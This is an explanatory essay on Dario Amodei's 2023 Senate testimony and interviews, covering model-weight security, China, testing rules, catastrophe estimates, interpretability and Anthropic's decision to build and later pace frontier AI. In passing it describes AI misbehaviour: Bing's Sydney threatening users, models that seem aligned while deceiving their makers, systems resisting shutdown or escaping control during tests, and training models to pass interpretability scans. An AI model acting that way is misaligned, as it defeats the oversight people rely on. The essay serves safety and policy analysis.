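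These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Amodei explained this at the hearing when Blumenthal asked about open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can monitor its use, change what it will answer and block users, but it loses these controls once the weights are public. Amodei thought the open models released by then carried fairly limited risks and saw a place for small and medium-sized ones, but he called the path towards larger ones "very dangerous". Someone who steals a model's weights can also use it without the developer's controls.

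Patel asked how Anthropic kept its methods from leaking. Amodei said that it told employees about a given training improvement only if they needed to know, so only very few people could leak all the secrets, though more could leak one. He compared this approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. He guaranteed that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would have a leaker and a spy.

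Anthropic was introducing a rule that no one could access its model weights alone. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which Anthropic published on the day of the hearing, describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. Anthropic suggested that the government require such controls of AI and cloud companies that wanted government contracts.

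Amodei's goal was for an attack on Anthropic to cost more than training a comparable model. He said the company was "not there yet", and the goal gets harder to reach as models become more expensive. Even if Anthropic reached it, a state with plenty of money but too few skilled researchers might still prefer to steal. When Patel asked about the Claude 2 weights, Amodei said that a state that made stealing them its top priority "would succeed".

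Patel wondered whether ordinary security might be enough, since large technology companies seemed to survive with it. Amodei pointed to a recent case in which hackers had read senior US officials' email through Microsoft, and said that other thefts might have gone unnoticed. He expected data centres to need physical protection too, because a determined attacker might go inside and take the data directly. People used to joke about building advanced AI in a data centre next to a nuclear power plant and a bunker. Amodei thought something like that might happen, though "not something quite as cartoonish".

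Two years later, Anthropic had strengthened its defences with more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, designed mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice. Perrigo reported in May 2025 that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to states, and aimed to be able to deter them by the time its models needed the next level of protection, ASL-4.

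*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, similarly describes the leading AI companies' security as built to stop criminals and disloyal employees but not states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but the failure is still awkward for a company that had put so much effort into limiting access.

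### China

China came up more than any other country in these conversations. Amodei told Patel that he had never been there, although he had worked for Baidu. He thought Chinese companies had concentrated on commercial products and neglected basic research on scaling until ChatGPT acted as a "starting gun". In August 2023 he thought the United States was substantially ahead.

Some people argued that the Chinese government would hold AI back because it values stability and control. Amodei thought this might be true of consumer products for a while, but he expected the government to pursue whatever worked best if it came to see AI as a source of national power. Patel asked whether China could build a competitive laboratory from stolen plans. Amodei was unsure how quickly it could, but said the possibility was one reason Anthropic focused on security.

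Stuart Russell, who had visited China the month before the hearing, told the senators that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He described most Chinese language models as inferior copies. At an event for 50 leading Chinese AI start-ups, he found that about 40 sold mainly to the state security services and were strongest at recognising faces, voices and ways of walking. Russell was describing what China already had, while Amodei was worried about what it might steal or decide to build, so they disagreed less than it might seem.

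### What Amodei asked for

In his written testimony, Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, require tests of new models and pay for research into testing. He said the three supported one another because a secure supply chain would preserve the American lead, which would allow the country to impose strict rules on its own companies, and better measurement would make those rules effective.

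Amodei used "supply chain" to mean the machines that make chips, the chips and the finished models. He said companies like his own should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. When Hawley asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said he knew little about that and was more concerned about American products ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do, since a very large share of AI chips depends on factories there. Amodei called Taiwan a "hot spot" and said he expected some of the dangers in two to three years, while moving chip production to the United States would take more like five to seven.

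Amodei compared new models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wanted developers to test models at regular points during training and again before release, checking first for threats to national security. The tests could also cover bias, privacy and a model's ability to escape human control. The companies' promises at the White House already included some testing, but he wanted a law requiring every new model to pass the tests before release.

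Amodei warned in writing that such rules might slow AI development considerably, and that the country might have to accept this. Ideally, he wrote, companies would instead compete to be the first able to release the next generation safely. He left the warning out of his spoken statement.

Amodei admitted that testing was a weak foundation for a law in 2023. Developers could not easily find out everything a model might do without releasing it widely, which is what creates the risk. He therefore asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and for a proposed national computing resource for researchers. Without good measurements, he told Blumenthal, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal mentioned a company that had used graduate students to test for biological dangers, whereas Anthropic had used leading experts, and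 asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but thought it mattered more that regulators could change a test once they learned it did not work. He also supported recalling unsafe models and requiring reports of serious failures. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the system.

By 2026 the US government had adopted parts of this programme, mostly without legislation. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing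 System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice. The government thus showed that it could keep a model off the market, as Amodei wanted, but it used export controls rather than a law requiring every model to pass the same tests.

In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

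## The chance of catastrophe, and the case for building AI anyway

Amodei wanted tests and security rules because he thought AI might do enormous harm. Near the end of his interview with Bartlett that autumn, he put the risk of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. The quotation appears in *AI Industry Leaders*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of warnings from people in the field. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quoted the same words eleven days after the interview came out, so there is little reason to doubt the quotation.

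According to IBTimes UK, Amodei included in the chance of catastrophe the risks that people, organisations or states would misuse AI, or that it would cause conflict among them, as well as the risk of "something going wrong with the model itself". IBTimes UK nevertheless opened its article with the chance of AI "destroying the world", which is a narrower event, since a war or an epidemic could be a catastrophe for civilisation and still leave most people alive.

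Amodei put the chance that "everything goes fine" at the remaining 75 to 90 percent. The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, such as decades of mass unemployment. He was probably giving a rough impression, not a careful breakdown of the possibilities.

### The other figures

In Utah in July, Kahn had asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong", Oreskovic reported. He did not define "wrong". He also told the audience not to "freak out" about threats to humanity's existence, which he placed at the far end of AI's exponential growth.

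The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO says jailbreaking AI systems could become a matter of "life and death"* reports that on Hard Fork that month, he gave "maybe a 10 percent chance" that developers would run out of good data, which would freeze AI at its existing level. If anything, that would make a catastrophe less likely.

In August Amodei would not give a number. Patel summarised three possibilities from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in March. Alignment, meaning the work of making a model pursue the ends its makers intend, might be trivial with slightly better versions of existing training, difficult but within the power of a large company, or practically impossible for human civilisation as it stands. Patel asked how likely each was. Amodei said he was "not super into" such questions and that all three deserved serious attention. He was more interested in what evidence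 would shift the probabilities. A minute or so later he volunteered that he had "a substantial probability mass" on complete disaster, though "in a completely different way than anyone had anticipated".

Two years later, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he answered, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios defined the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so his estimate may have been for a different event than the one he was asked about. In January 2026, Amodei said the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but he did not give a figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* still quoted the 25 percent in September 2026.

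The wording of these answers is too loose to show that his estimate rose from 10 or 20 percent to 25. He never specified extinction, and each answer is compatible with the same rough view, that a terrible outcome is less likely than a good one but far from remote.

### What P(doom) leaves open

Suppose, for example, that someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance of AI escaping control with disastrous results, an 8 percent chance of disastrous misuse and a 7 percent chance that AI sets off a disastrous war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.93), or 18.7 percent. This person could honestly answer 5 percent or 18.7 percent, depending on what the interviewer meant by doom. The real risks are probably not independent. Amodei pointed out to Patel that if a model could take over the world on its own, a small group that controlled the model could use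 it to do the same. With those three numbers, the total could range from 8 percent, if the dangers overlapped as much as possible, to 20 percent, if no two ever occurred together.

Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave two such estimates in a single interview. Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50-50, and the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 percent. The first estimate assumes that human-level AI exists, a condition Amodei did not attach to his.

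Amodei gave no deadline either. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, explained in 2011 why a deadline matters. He said that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that it made a big difference whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. He put the chance of it happening within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

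It is also unclear how anyone arrives at these numbers. Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei, put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent in July 2023 and explained some of his reasoning. He thought AI had a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and that it was then more likely than not that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Critics can dispute either estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that he actually put the risk above 50 percent but did not give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, so his public estimate partly reflects their opinions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has noted that people would work harder to prevent a disaster if they thought it likely, and an estimate may or may not account for that.

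These objections are good reasons not to compare one person's P(doom) with another's to the nearest few points, but describing the risk in words is usually worse. In his Senate testimony, Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", which a senator could have taken to mean one in a thousand or one in two. His answer to Bartlett ruled out both, and it let people ask whether his company was behaving as though he believed it.

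Many more people asked this in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. That is lower than Amodei's 25 percent but more alarming, because it covers only extinction and has a deadline. In 2023 an Anthropic employee had given Roose a higher estimate over lunch, a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Axios remarked that people inside a lab can use 10 percent to mean they are very uncertain, but that hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds of disaster.

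### Why he was worried

Amodei explained his fear most fully to Patel, basing it on two claims. The first is that AI models will at some point, if not already, be so powerful and able to act on their own that people would have basically no way to stop one that wanted to destroy humanity. The second is that developers are bad at controlling their models. A model can give a million different replies to a million questions, and nobody can check them all in advance. Training is also indirect, so its effects can surprise developers. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and behaved obsessively, presumably against its makers' wishes.

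Amodei thought these two claims were enough to justify serious worry. Many researchers also argue that almost any goal would lead a capable enough system to seek resources and resist being switched off. He found this abstract argument "not uncompelling", but he wasn't really convinced by it and didn't think the case for safety work depended on it.

He therefore rejected both the view that AI would be safe by default and the view that it was bound to end badly. The same general methods had produced both Claude and Sydney, and he expected the outcome with very powerful models to depend on details in the same way. He thought developers might get everything right, or might change one thing without realising it was connected to another and end up with a model that tried to turn people into pumpkins. He compared such models to giants standing in a landscape, who could break everything just by moving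 their arms.

This is why he disliked talk of "solving" alignment, as if it were a mathematical problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which a single proof would settle. He preferred to compare it to juggling. He could juggle three balls but would almost certainly drop them if he tried five, though people get better with practice. He hoped that over the next two to three years developers would learn to tell good models from bad ones and find more ways of training them, leaving fewer ways for things to go wrong.

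An example with invented numbers shows how much this learning could matter. If each new generation of models brings a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the risk starts at 2 percent and developers halve it with each generation, the total chance is about 4 percent.

The comparison with juggling is flawed because a juggler can pick up dropped balls and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone. On this view, developers need a solution before they build such a system, and practising on weaker models helps only if the lessons still hold for stronger ones. Amodei acknowledged to Patel that the most worried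 people expect weaker models to seem aligned while deceiving their makers, in which case good behaviour today would be weak evidence of alignment. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it".

Amodei partly accepted the point about first tries. He said that testing a very powerful model could become "more of a one shot thing", with some risk that the model takes over during the test. He wanted developers to approach that level gradually, perhaps testing each time the compute doubled. They would look for abilities a model would need to survive on its own, such as opening a cloud computing account and earning money. They would set their limits well below the point of real danger. This plan is sensible, but it works only if dangerous abilities grow slowly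 enough for the tests to catch them early. Amodei had told Patel about an hour earlier that specific abilities sometimes arrive very abruptly.

### Looking inside

Amodei placed most of his hope for settling such questions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of Anthropic's research that studies a model's inner workings. Observing a model's behavior shows only what it did in the situations somebody tried. He wanted something closer to an X-ray, which might show what the model would do in other situations.

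Amodei proposed treating alignment methods as an extended training set and interpretability as an extended test set. He borrowed the idea from ordinary machine learning, in which researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another they have kept back. He said this would work only if developers never trained a model to look good on the interpretability tests.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that one model in ten has dangerous aims, and that a scan catches nine out of ten of these with no false alarms. Of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones would pass, so about 1 percent of the passing models would be dangerous. If the developers then trained the models against the scan until the dangerous ones always passed, that share would return to 10 percent, making the scan useless. Amodei thought that even looking at the results too often could do some of the same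 damage, because people would start choosing whatever happened to pass.

Patel doubted that understanding small circuits in a model would show whether it wanted to kill people. Economists, he said, can study how restaurants, tourism and baking work and still not know whether there will be a recession in five years. Amodei answered that he did not need every detail. Brain scans can predict better than chance whether someone is a psychopath, he said, and he hoped to find similarly broad signs in a model, such as plans that differ from what it tells people, or a lot of computation used for manipulation. He still wanted researchers to study the smallest circuits, because he thought this would give them the knowledge to recognise the broad signs.

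Better than chance is a low standard for a machine that nobody could stop. In 2023 Amodei described interpretability as nowhere near ready, and he did not expect it ever to provide a guarantee. He also thought it might show that training moved problems around inside a model instead of removing them, in which case he would conclude that alignment was very hard. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion from the autumn of 2023, one participant thought it quite unlikely that interpretability would yield a good positive case for a model's safety within five years. In September 2026 Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. There may have been plenty of progress on smaller problems by then, but the problem that most worried Amodei was still unsolved after his two to three years.

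### Why build it at all

Amodei's simplest reason for building AI was that it could do a great deal of good. He told Bartlett that if people avoided the dangers, AI might cure cancer, lengthen human life and solve problems such as mental illness.

He also believed that somebody would build AI anyway. Patel asked what he would have done as a physicist invited to join the Manhattan Project. Amodei said that in a war with the Nazis he saw little choice, since somebody would probably have built the atomic bomb within about ten years. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he later called progress in AI "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." This argument is harder to accept from the head of a leading AI company than from an observer, because every company in the race can use it, and their decisions to carry on are much of why the race is so hard to stop.

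His more distinctive argument was that safety research needs the most advanced models, and he described scaling and safety as two snakes coiled around each other. In 2018 he and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about a method called debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them. The method was easy to think of, but the models of the time could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge them, so researchers could not find out whether it worked. Powerful models also helped with interpretability, which had seemed an exception because researchers had made a lot of progress on small models. OpenAI used a powerful model to help explain the insides of weaker ones, and Anthropic found this useful too.

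The debate example convincingly shows that some researchers need access to very good models, but a company could in principle build such models without selling them. The difficulty would be paying for them. Patel asked how Anthropic would keep up when a single model cost $10 billion. Amodei said Anthropic could fall behind and work with weaker models, though he doubted it would learn enough that way, or it could find the money and accept the trade-offs. He also said the danger might by then be serious enough for companies or governments to decide to scale more slowly, which Anthropic would support and he hoped would happen.

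He thought the trade-offs of staying in were better than they looked because of a "race to the top", his term for competitors coming under pressure to match a company that adopts a safer practice. He told Patel that part of Anthropic's plan was to make other organisations more like itself. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he gave as examples Anthropic's scaling policy, which others had followed, and its decision to hold back the first Claude for about six months. Anthropic lost business by waiting, as Amodei said, but the delay is weaker evidence than the policy because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and the race began anyway.

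### The case against Anthropic

Critics think Anthropic speeds up the AI race. Some trace the problem back to its founders' earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in October 2023 that people who believe they are playing Russian roulette with the Earth should stop. ControlAI complained the same month that companies which thought their products might kill everyone were "calling the shots" on regulation. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an essay by Amodei, that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

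Amodei told Patel that the trade-offs of keeping Anthropic at the frontier were "net positive, but have a lot in both directions".

This dispute depends on how much Anthropic changes the chance of catastrophe, which Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent does not measure. Suppose the chance would be 20 percent if the company did not exist. If Anthropic's research and example reduce it to 18 percent, Amodei is right to carry on, but if the extra competition raises it to 22 percent, he should stop. Both results fall within his range. He has never publicly estimated the difference Anthropic makes, which would be even harder to estimate than the total. Soares's argument also has a gap here, because Anthropic's departure would not stop other companies from building AI. His argument is much stronger against the industry as a whole.

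### Slowing down

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic tried to decide in advance when to slow down. The company measures several kinds of risk as its models grow, and has to tighten its security and its rules for releasing models once those risks reach certain levels. If the protections are not ready, it has to wait. Hubinger, already at Anthropic, argued that year that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to propose, and that good policies of this kind were a necessary first step.

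Anthropic had not yet worked out what it would require of the most dangerous models. The contributor who doubted interpretability called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", though "probably ok-ish". The same contributor thought good policies might reduce the risk about fivefold, but not to 1 percent. A fivefold reduction would turn Amodei's 10 to 25 percent into 2 to 5 percent, if it applied equally to every danger he was counting. That improvement would be enormous, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than people accept from a nuclear reactor.

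In later interviews, Amodei rejected a general pause. He said that rival countries would not stop and that anyone who proposed even a slight slowdown would be up against many trillions of dollars of capital. He also said he would call on everyone to stop building AI if safety techniques failed to advance along with its abilities. One critic noted that this commits him to little as long as he expects safety techniques to advance.

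In November 2026 Amodei slowed Anthropic down slightly. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and according to *The making of Anthropic* he promised at the listing to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to give way to business pressure on safety. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

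This was the kind of voluntary restraint he had told Patel he would support, and it came when new shareholders had strong reasons to want speed. But smaller-scale research continued, and the delay did not bind any other company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits, unless its competitors also wait.
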